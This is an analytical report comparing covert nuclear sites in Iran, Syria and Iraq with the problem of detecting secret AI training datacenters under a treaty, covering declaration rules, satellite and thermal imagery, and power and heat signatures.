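In its defence, Iran said it had reported Fordow early. Its original arrangement with the IAEA normally required it to submit design information on a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under that rule, Iran did not yet have to report Natanz when the exiles named it in 2002. In 2003 it accepted a stricter version, known as revised Code 3.1, under which a state must notify the agency as soon as it decides to build. In March 2007 it stopped applying the revision and considered itself bound only by the older rule. By that rule, its September 2009 letter about Fordow, which was due to open in 2011, was well ahead of the deadline, and Iran presented it as voluntary cooperation.

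The IAEA replied that the stricter revised code still applied to Iran, so the notice was late even if Iran had decided to build in late 2007. The legal argument depended partly on the date of that decision, which was disputed. The design information suggested 2006, when Iran still accepted the revised code.

An AI treaty could easily leave the same gap. If the duty to declare a datacenter began when the chips arrived, a state could build the hall, substation and cooling plant in secret and, if caught, say that its deadline had not yet come. If the duty began with the decision to build, an undeclared empty building would already be a violation. Inspectors would still have to show what the building was for, but they could ask about it much sooner.

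### Hiding a site and protecting it

Iran described Fordow as "passive defence", a way of keeping enrichment going under attack, while Western governments called it concealment. Building inside a mountain can help with both, but the two aims often conflict. The best way to keep a site secret is to make it look ordinary, which is why Iraq's Tarmiya site had no ring of air defences. Protecting a site calls for tunnels, fences and reinforced entrances, and tunnelling leaves heaps of broken rock that satellites can photograph.

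Exposure ended Fordow's secrecy, but the thick rock above the plant still protected it. The Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards Obligations at Qom* pointed out that Iran would now have to run the plant under safeguards and could no longer enrich there in secret. Iran began enriching to nearly 20% at Fordow around the end of 2011, stopped enrichment there under the 2015 nuclear deal, resumed in 2019 and reached 60% in 2022. For most of that time inspectors knew what the plant was producing, and Iran's opponents could threaten it only with the largest conventional bombs.

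The value of discovering a buried site therefore depends on how the other parties can respond. Its depth does not hinder sanctions or diplomatic pressure, but if they would have to destroy the site, it may be too deep even after they find it.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The same day Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place.

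The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, when its bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s, the heaviest American bunker-busting bombs, on Fordow and Natanz (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the June attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan (Iran International, 2025, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*).

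The bombing also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps for the inspectors' return, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later strikes hit nuclear sites including Natanz. The IAEA, which had resumed some inspections at undamaged sites, stopped them again. Fighting continued on and off, and by late November there was still no formal peace.

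In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran said it could not discuss inspections while the American president threatened to bomb its nuclear facilities, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also worried that information from the inspections would leak, and complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. The IAEA answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations.

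Iran has reason to worry that declared sites will be targeted, though it also has an obvious interest in avoiding scrutiny. Seven of the facilities hit in June 2025 were declared sites that held declared nuclear material. Declaring a site reveals its location to potential attackers, and a government that expects to be bombed has less reason to declare the next one. Parties to an AI treaty would face the same problem if they kept open the option of attacking one another's datacenters.

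### Pickaxe Mountain

Western governments now worry most about Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex whose location is publicly known. It is about a mile from Natanz and up to 100 m deep in granite. Iran has said since 2021 that the complex will house centrifuge manufacturing. Western intelligence agencies suspect an undeclared enrichment plant as well, according to FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

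Satellite images have shown a lot about the outside of the complex but very little about the inside. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year, including hardened tunnel entrances, paved roads and the levelling of excavated rock. Israeli intelligence reportedly believed that Iran had moved centrifuges into the tunnels. According to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026), the images could neither confirm nor disprove this. On 26 November Donald Trump said that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" in the area but would certainly hit the mountain in any new round of strikes.

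Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has said that satellite pictures cannot show what is happening at the site and that inspectors should check. He was right about the pictures, but CSIS, the Washington think tank that analysed them, observed that his government was keeping the inspectors out. Iran can therefore keep the mountain's purpose secret while leaving it in plain view. This concealment is weaker than Fordow's was before 2009, but much easier to maintain.

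New tunnels can also cause false alarms. In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security drew attention to a tunnel site near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, where visible work had started about 11 months earlier. The institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose, but Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said the layout resembled Iranian missile bases. Iran digs many tunnels for military reasons, so a new one is weak evidence of enrichment. Similarly, a new datacenter would be weak evidence of forbidden training in a country that builds dozens of them.

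### What inspectors can still account for

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Since the attacks of February 2026, inspectors have visited only those at Bushehr, where a power reactor runs on Russian fuel. Their most recent visit was in September. The agency depends on commercial satellite images and older records for everything else. It can see damage and traffic in the images, such as the vehicles it noticed around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan in early 2026, but not uranium.

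The Isfahan enrichment plant shows that a declaration is of little use to inspectors without access. Iran has formally declared the plant, so it is not secret in the legal sense, but the IAEA said in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats and the Institute for Science and International Security think the plant is inside the Isfahan tunnels. Inspectors know less about it than they knew about Fordow a month after Fordow became public.

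The most pressing unknown is what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, and the agency had verified all but 8 kg of it. The agency cannot say how much remains or where it is. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges that the stockpile probably survived the strikes of June 2025. The association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that, as the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had already taken "special measures" to protect equipment and material, and promised to explain them later.

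Centrifuges are even harder to count. Inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them since February 2021, more than four years before the bombing, so nobody outside Iran can say how many it built or stored in that time. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium. The equivalent for AI chips would be a broken chain of custody. Inspectors could recount the chips at a state's known sites, but the count would not show where the others had gone.

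These two gaps make each other worse. Enriching 60% uranium to weapons grade takes only about 60 units of separative work per bomb, roughly a hundredth of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. About 500 IR-1 centrifuges could do that in three months, as could far fewer of Iran's newer machines, so the enrichment plant inspectors would have to find could be a sixth the size of Fordow or smaller. Iran would still have to recover the material, turn it into metal and build a weapon.

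## Syria: the reactor at al-Kibar

Syria secretly built a nuclear reactor between about 2001 and 2007 near al-Kibar, on the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA required it to declare the reactor. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, shortly before it was ready to run. Unlike Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain, Syria's reactor stood in the open. Analysts had seen the building on satellite images but could not identify it.

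The design resembled that of the Yongbyon reactor, where North Korea made plutonium for its bombs. Graphite blocks slow the neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction, so the operator needs no enrichment plant. Carbon dioxide gas carries off the heat. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) puts the Syrian reactor's possible heat output at 25 MW or more. Such a reactor makes roughly 0.9 g of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so running at 25 MW for 270 days a year would yield about 6 kg. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, called the annual output enough for one or two weapons. Lewis, in *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate*, thought "or two" was a stretch, and 6 kg is slightly less than the 8 kg the IAEA uses as its yardstick for one weapon.

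### A reactor disguised as a plain box

Analysts knew that Yongbyon, seen from above, has a tall, thin stack for venting carbon dioxide and a thick cooling tower. Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack* (2008) says their absence at al-Kibar had long puzzled its author. The Syrian building's outline resembled Yongbyon's at first, but once the main reactor hall was complete, the builders added thin outer walls and a light false roof, which turned it into a plain box. They had also built a considerable part of it below ground, so it looked smaller and shallower than it was. It stood in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor.

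The reactor needed no cooling tower because it could use river water. A pump house on the bank sent water through pipes up the canyon to an underground tank. From there the water would have passed through heat exchangers in the reactor building and returned to the river by a separate pipe. The builders also buried the high-voltage cables and transformers, as Iraq had buried the power lines at Tarmiya. David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security concluded in *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008) that Syria had gone to "astonishing lengths" to hide such features.

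As at Tarmiya, the site had no visible air defences or heavy security. According to Israeli accounts, President Bashar al-Assad also kept the project from most of his military leadership.

It's unclear whether the disguise would have survived the reactor's start-up. Israel destroyed the plant before it produced any heat, so nobody could look for warm water flowing back into the Euphrates. The reference cluster would be harder to hide, because it would give off at least three times as much heat as this reactor.

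### How analysts found the building and then identified it

On 24 April 2008 American officials told reporters how US intelligence had learned of the reactor (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). The first lead was information, obtained by 2001, about contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. US intelligence later traced these contacts back to about 1997. By 2003 it judged that they probably concerned nuclear work, but it didn't know what the two countries were doing or where. In 2005 it received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region.

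Analysts then searched satellite images of the region and noticed a large, unidentified building near al-Kibar. The only good older images showed it already complete on the outside, so they had missed the stage of construction when its shape would have revealed that it was a reactor. The finished building had none of the features they expected of a reactor, such as a massive electricity supply, large ventilation equipment or a visible cooling system.

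Israel had been slow to notice the project as well. *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) traces its early suspicions to 2004, after the discovery of Libya's secret nuclear programme had surprised Israeli intelligence leaders. The breakthrough came in early March 2007, when Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, was in Vienna for an IAEA board meeting. While he was out, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the home where he was staying and copied data from his computer, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012). The data included about three dozen colour photographs taken inside the building during construction, some showing North Korean workers, according to Ynet's *IAF dropped 17 tons of explosives on Syria reactor in '07*. The Mossad's director took the findings to Washington that spring.

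The photographs that the American officials later released showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel and, on top of the vessel, vertical tubes for control rods and fuel. Both were features of a gas-cooled reactor, and the tubes were arranged much like those at Yongbyon. The officials would not say who had obtained the pictures.

The photographs of a reactor could have been taken in another building or forged. To check, analysts traced the features visible inside, from a crawlspace to a wall, a window and a ventilation duct, and found the same window and duct on satellite images. They reported that all the doors, windows and holes in the walls matched. They also considered other uses for the building, but it had no power lines to carry electricity out, no turbines or fuel store for an oil-fired power station and no pipes for irrigation. Syria also already had facilities better suited to research.

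Imagery showed where the building was, but it took information from inside to establish what it was. The public debate after the bombing supports this, because outside experts at first had only the imagery. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, searched a commercial image taken on 10 August 2007 and found a tall building about 780 m from the river, with a pump station on the bank. They wrote only that it "may" house a reactor, even though they already knew Israel had bombed something in the area. ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, was among the sceptics, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Jeffrey Lewis, another analyst, recalled on an Arms Control Wonk (2018) podcast that he had considered the satellite photographs insufficient.

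For an AI treaty, the time this search took is as worrying as its difficulty. The Americans needed about two years to get from a regional lead to a firm identification, which they made only months before the reactor could have started. Syria had taken about six years to build it. Large AI datacenters take less than a third as long to build, so a search at the same pace could end after the site had opened.

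### The bombing and the clean-up

By early August 2007 Syria had finished the pump house and pipeline, the last work that satellites could observe. American officials thought the reactor could start at any time, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing. They had been considering diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence and decided to act alone. Just after midnight on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel, eight Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the building.

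Syrian crews began to clear the ruins within days, often at night or under tarpaulins, and opened holes in the building, probably to take out heavy equipment. On 10 October they blew up what was left. The heavily reinforced concrete survived the blast, which exposed parts of the interior that the false walls had hidden. Satellites photographed structures that matched a reactor vessel, shielded rooms for heat exchangers and a probable pool for used fuel. By the end of the month the crews had buried everything, and they later put up a light metal building on top.

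This behaviour is evidence of a reactor but not proof, since a government might also clear away a secret missile plant. The changes to the water pipes are harder to explain innocently. Syria told the IAEA that the river pumps had served a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km away, but satellite images showed no connection to that plant before the bombing. Syria built one afterwards and removed sections of the pipe that had run back to the river.

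The United States waited more than seven months to publish its evidence because it feared that doing so would push Syria to retaliate against Israel. The delay may have helped to avoid a war, but it also meant inspectors arrived long after the debris was gone. The IAEA later complained that governments had withheld the information and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

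### What American officials were sure of

The officials who briefed reporters in 2008 gave separate confidence levels for the four things they had told President George W. Bush.

| Judgement | Confidence at the time of the bombing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs matched to satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High | A decade of contacts and visits |
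| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, rising afterwards | The design, a cargo shipment in 2006 and North Korean officials in the area |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of the rest of a programme |

The officials believed the last judgement, and could think of no other reason for Syria to take the risk. They gave it low confidence because they had little direct evidence. They had found neither work on a weapon design nor a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. Yongbyon has such a plant beside its reactor. When a reporter pointed out that al-Kibar had none, one official agreed that the project made no sense without one. The officials also could not say where Syria would get its uranium fuel.

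One of them attributed this care to earlier experience, presumably the error over Iraq. This time the distinction between belief and evidence affected policy. Bush later wrote that he had refused an Israeli request to bomb the reactor because his intelligence agencies could not confirm that it was part of a weapons programme.

The missing separation plant was weaker evidence of innocence than it may have seemed. Syria would not have needed one until the first fuel had spent months in the reactor and then cooled, so it could have built the plant later.

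### What the IAEA could establish without Syria's help

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit al-Kibar once, in June 2008. Their samples contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, which the IAEA judged improbable given the particles' form and distribution. Syria then refused further access to the site and to three other locations allegedly connected with it, saying they were military. The IAEA replied that Syria's safeguards agreement contained no exemption for military sites.

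Syria maintained that the building had been a missile facility and that the area lacked the electricity, treated water and skilled staff for a reactor. The inspectors had seen the river pumps running and the electrical equipment that powered them. They calculated that the pumps could cool a 25 MW reactor and found no reason for a missile facility to be connected to the pumps.

Syria's purchases of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation, also raised questions. Its atomic energy commission bought large quantities between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the purpose given in the shipping papers was acid filtration. The commission stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

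In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It used that wording because the building and its debris were gone, and added that it cannot obtain absolute proof of compliance or violation and has to draw reasonable inferences. It could reach no conclusion about the other three locations. The following month the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council, but Assad's government still did not explain the site.

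### What emerged after Assad fell

Inspectors took samples at the three related locations in 2024. The agency reported in September 2025 that those from one location contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards making fuel, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). The authorities who took over after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 said they had no information that could explain the particles, but promised full access.

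On 17 July 2026 they wrote to the IAEA about a site that Syria had never declared. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, went there in August with inspectors, who had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes were fuel rods, roughly one full load for a reactor like Yongbyon's, and the rest was scrap and waste. The IAEA also established that Syria had made the fuel itself, in an undeclared plant.

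Excavation at al-Kibar uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) says the agency's report of 1 September 2026 confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor there. However, the follow-up article, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026), still quotes the phrase "very likely". On 9 September the board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach.

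These discoveries fill one of the gaps that American officials acknowledged in 2008. The fuel existed, but they could not say where it was. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) also gives a partial answer on plutonium, reporting that the IAEA linked one of the three related locations to "planned reprocessing activities". If that is right, Syria intended to separate plutonium, though it may not have built the plant, and a weapons purpose is more likely than it looked in 2008. Grossi called the reactor very efficient at producing weapons material, but said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

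Inspectors did not reach the fuel until almost 19 years after the bombing. Uranium is so dense that 73 tonnes of the metal would fill less than 4 cubic metres if packed solid, though rods and boxes take up more room. Some governments may have known about the store before Syria's letter, since Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that American diplomacy with Syria and Israel preceded the visit. The IAEA gained access to the fuel only because a new government had no interest in protecting the old one's secret.

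## Electricity, heat and what satellites can see

The analysts who first looked at al-Kibar doubted it was a reactor, partly because they could see no heavy power supply or cooling system. A large AI cluster needs both, and they are probably its most conspicuous features from outside. Anyone who knows roughly which chips a state has can estimate in advance how large the power and cooling systems would be.

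### The power that 100,000 H100s need

An H100 uses up to 700 W, so 100,000 of them use 70 MW. Their servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and power converters, and hundreds of network switches connect them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total at about 150 MW, or perhaps 200 MW with denser hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, which scales up to 120 MW. The overhead factors in Epoch AI's *Methodology* provide a check:

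IT power = number of chips × power per chip × 1.74

facility power = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

The factor of 1.74, which Epoch took from a newer Nvidia system, covers the rest of the servers and the network. The second factor covers cooling and electrical losses. For 100,000 H100s, this gives 122 MW of IT power and 146 to 171 MW for the whole site, so 150 MW is a reasonable round figure.

Other chips can need much more power for the same computing. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that a site in northern China has 169 MW of IT power but only 32,000 H100e, because it uses Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down to comply with American export rules. At that efficiency the reference cluster would need about 530 MW, compared with about 120 MW for Google's mixture of chips, as implied by Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Export controls therefore have the side effect of helping inspectors, because a state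 that cannot get the most efficient chips has to build a larger and more visible site.

Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat. Chips don't move anything or store energy, and the light leaving the building through optical fibres carries away a negligible amount. The operator has some choice about where the heat leaves the site but cannot avoid releasing it. Removing 150 MW of heat with river water that warms by 10 °C takes about 3.6 cubic metres of water a second. Cooling towers that relied entirely on evaporation would lose more than 5,000 cubic metres a day, about as much as two Olympic swimming pools hold.

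### Nuclear sites by the same measure

A centrifuge plant uses very little power compared with a datacenter. The arms control researcher R. Scott Kemp wrote in 2014 that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator (quoted in Milan 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges had roughly that output. Each centrifuge, with its share of the pumps and ventilation, probably used less than 300 W, which would put the whole plant below 0.9 MW.

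Iraq's calutrons needed far more. The table gives approximate figures for the nuclear sites and for three versions of the reference cluster.

| Site | Electricity (MW) | Heat (MW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges | under 1 | under 1 | 300 W per machine |
| al-Kibar reactor | pumps and blowers only | 25 or more | IAEA estimate |
| Tarmiya calutron plant, if completed | 150–175 | up to 150–175 | Capacity of its power supply |
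| Reference cluster, H100s | 120–170 | 120–170 | Estimates above |
| Reference cluster, hardware as at Colossus 2 | 100–120 | 100–120 | Epoch AI site data, with cooling |
| Reference cluster, Huawei chips as at Horinger | 250–290 | 250–290 | Epoch AI site data, with cooling |

An H100 cluster would use more than 150 times as much power as Fordow and release about six times as much heat as al-Kibar. By this measure, AI is much harder to hide than modern enrichment. The closest match is Tarmiya, which analysts failed to identify. Its power came through buried cables from a distant substation, which the Federation of American Scientists rates at 150 MW. Iraq told the first inspectors that the plant made transformers, which was implausible but might have explained some of the electrical equipment. But Tarmiya never ran at full power, so outsiders had no chance to look for its heat.

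### A signature that shrinks

Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. Over five years that compounds to about 10.5 times (1.6⁵), so a cluster with the same computing power as the reference cluster would need roughly 14 MW instead of 150 MW. A site of that size would be hard to pick out, because about 500 datacenters around the world already had more than 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate they also cite.

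Recent sites suggest slower progress. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every 7 months, and the record for electrical power every 10 months. Together, these trends imply that computing per watt has risen about 1.4 times a year at the largest sites. At that rate, the reference cluster's power would fall from 150 MW to 25 MW in five years. But the change from H100s to the hardware at Colossus 2 cut the IT power needed for the same computing by only about 30% over roughly two years. At that pace, the cluster would still need about 60 MW after five years. Part of the difference may come from the unit, because H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations and leave out newer chips' gains in 4-bit arithmetic.

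Better training methods further reduce the power needed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. If this continued and chips also became 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, a training run that takes 150 MW today would take about 7 MW in two years.

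So far, developers have used these gains to train larger models. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the Stargate site at Abilene will need more than 250 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4. The record for power at one site has more than doubled each year. A state secretly trying to keep up with the leaders would therefore need a site that became more conspicuous every year.

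A treaty could remove that protection. If the other parties stopped increasing their training runs, a cheating state would only have to exceed a fixed limit, and the power needed to do so would keep falling as chips improved. The treaty might also slow chip development by reducing demand, but inspectors could hardly rely on that. A rule requiring inspections of every site above 100 MW might be adequate at first but too lax a few years later.

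### Measuring a site that analysts have found

Epoch AI's database is the largest public demonstration of what outsiders can learn from pictures of datacenters. In late November 2026 it covered 96 sites with a combined facility power of 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Epoch's analysts identify a modern AI datacenter by its combination of outdoor or rooftop cooling units, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A warehouse of the same size usually has loading bays and trucks around its edges instead.

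Analysts can also estimate how much power a site uses from its cooling units. They count the units, measure the fans and apply a statistical model that Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit implied 212 MW.

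Most results are less exact. The model's estimates are between 77% and 118% of the separate figures Epoch has for comparison. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Accuracy at new sites is probably somewhat lower, because Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data. Estimates based on the product specifications alone could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

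Imagery can also help distinguish AI buildings from other datacenters. At Horinger, workers began clearing three zones at the same time, but only two later had enough cooling for AI work. In March 2026 analysts saw condensed vapour above cooling towers on the first building, which suggested it was still running. They saw none above the towers on another building, which still had a crane over it, and concluded it was not yet fully operating.

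The method has also produced large errors. Epoch's analysts at first calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard datacenter is a bigger problem for treaty inspectors. It can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, but the cooling model doesn't cover it because it has no obvious fans outside, even though Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space.

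The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) tests similar methods on two sites, and its author also contributed to Epoch's project. One site is a 100 MW datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with a power capacity close to the reference cluster's. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. However, satellite images from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Satellite images can therefore be used to check a construction schedule without relying on the owner.

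The other site is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which now belongs to SpaceXAI. The author estimated the capacity of a new substation there at 150 MW by comparing its size with a neighbouring substation's, and this matched the local utility's figures. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

Knowing a datacenter's power and size may not reveal which chips it holds or who owns them. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building, or how much power it uses. The Federation's study accepts that cameras cannot see chips but says capacity can be roughly estimated, and Epoch's record mostly supports this. For a Chinese site with 221 MW of IT power, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips "possibly"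 belong to ByteDance.

### Searching for a site that nobody has announced

Almost all of these successes began with a tip. Epoch finds datacenters through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and uses satellite images mainly to study them afterwards. For example, its analysts read that Amazon had datacenters in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have occasionally found sites without a tip, as when they were searching for one of Meta's buildings in an Ohio business park and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

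A picture of the Ajman site from May 2024 showed temporary storage units and two fenced construction yards. Khazna did not announce the project until October. Without the announcement, an analyst would have had little reason to connect the yards with AI. The Federation of American Scientists study concludes that satellite photographs work well for following construction but poorly for finding datacenters from scratch, partly because many of the buildings look too generic.

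Known sites are therefore an easy test for a method meant to find secret ones. The analysts know where to look and often roughly when the site should open. They can correct their estimates with permits and company statements, and the owners had no reason to disguise the buildings. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. Most of the sites in it are American, so coverage may be weakest in the countries where a treaty would most need it.

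Governments have more satellites and could buy any pictures they lacked. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one set of images would cost about $500,000 for Deir ez-Zor province, where American analysts searched for the Syrian reactor, and about $140 million for China. A treaty body could afford that, but it would also need repeated pictures to catch construction, and people or software able to pick out a suspicious building among many thousands of ordinary ones. According to the Federation's study, automatic detection of datacenters is still mainly conceptual.

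Construction is the best time to look. Before the roof goes on, the foundations can show how the builders intend to arrange the rows of equipment. Builders usually add the cooling units and substation after the roof and walls, so inspectors need a series of pictures. At al-Kibar, analysts had no good pictures from before the outside of the building was complete. If a treaty body photographed every large construction site each month and kept the pictures, it could go back to them after a tip.

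### Thermal imaging

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight, but thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so they can work at night. Warmer surfaces give off more of it, so thermal images may show whether a finished building is operating. Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising because the heat from large numbers of chips is difficult to mask (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024).

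What a thermal camera can see depends heavily on its resolution. Teague and colleagues note that thermal images from the Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 m, so each pixel averages the temperature over a hectare. The 14 cooling fans at the Google building in Omaha have a combined opening of about 330 square metres, or 3% of a pixel. If those openings looked 20 °C warmer than their surroundings, they would raise the pixel's average by less than 1 °C, a smaller effect than sunshine on a dark roof can have.

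The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 m. At that scale each fan opening would cover about two pixels, and an analyst could compare it directly with the roof beside it. SatVu, which operates the satellite, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images show a datacenter's cooling starting up, often days or weeks before any public announcement.

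SatVu sells thermal images, and its example is again a datacenter whose location is already known. The Federation's study left thermal imaging for future research. Thick cloud blocks infrared, although SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather". Warm air and vapour carry away much of a datacenter's heat without heating any surface visible to the camera, so a satellite that passes over at the wrong moment may record only a slightly warm roof. Heat discharged into deep or fast-moving water would also be hard to detect.

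Heat is also poor evidence of what a building does. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu plans to use the same approach to monitor blast furnaces, cement kilns and gas flares. A bitcoin mine resembles an AI datacenter even more closely, because it is also made up of halls full of hot chips. Thermal images would be most useful for checking a list of suspicious buildings, for instance to show that a supposed warehouse was giving off heat all night.

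### Electricity records and other large users

Investigators could also track electricity use. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could obtain a suspect country's grid data through espionage, or that treaty members could allow measuring devices on their grids. In principle, investigators could then estimate a site's computing from its energy use. The reference cluster would use about 360 GWh during a 100-day run at 150 MW. But the estimate depends on the chips, and the sites described above differ by a factor of six in power per H100e. Wasil and colleagues accept that rough measurements may reveal only large violations.

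National electricity statistics would be almost useless for finding a hidden datacenter. Economists have used China's electricity consumption to check whether its official growth figures were exaggerated, but they were looking for discrepancies across a whole economy. China uses roughly 10,000 TWh a year, an average of about 1,100 GW, and the 150 MW reference cluster would add about one part in 8,000. In a smaller country such as Iran, it would add between 0.3% and 0.4%, which ordinary errors in the statistics could still hide. Measurements at individual substations would be much more useful, because 150 MW is a large share of what one substation delivers.

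Many legitimate sites use that much power. An aluminium smelter producing about 90,000 tonnes a year, small by modern standards, needs around 150 MW day and night. Steelworks and chemical plants can need as much. If sites of this size used only a tenth of China's electricity, there would be more than 700 of them. If analysts could correctly dismiss 95% of these from satellite images, they would still have at least 35 innocent sites to investigate along with the secret cluster. Inspectors with a right to visit could manage that many, but it is far too many for governments to make public accusations based on power use alone.

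A site with its own generators might not appear in grid records, but generating power locally usually adds to the heat it gives off. A gas turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn 375 MW of gas to supply 150 MW. The whole site would then give off 375 MW of heat, two and a half times as much as with grid power, and would need about 850,000 cubic metres of gas a day. That much gas requires a pipeline or a local gas field, which investigators can look for separately.

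Turbines are also visible from above. At Colossus 1, the developer had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the developer began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. The people who paid for the flight already suspected a violation and knew which site to photograph.

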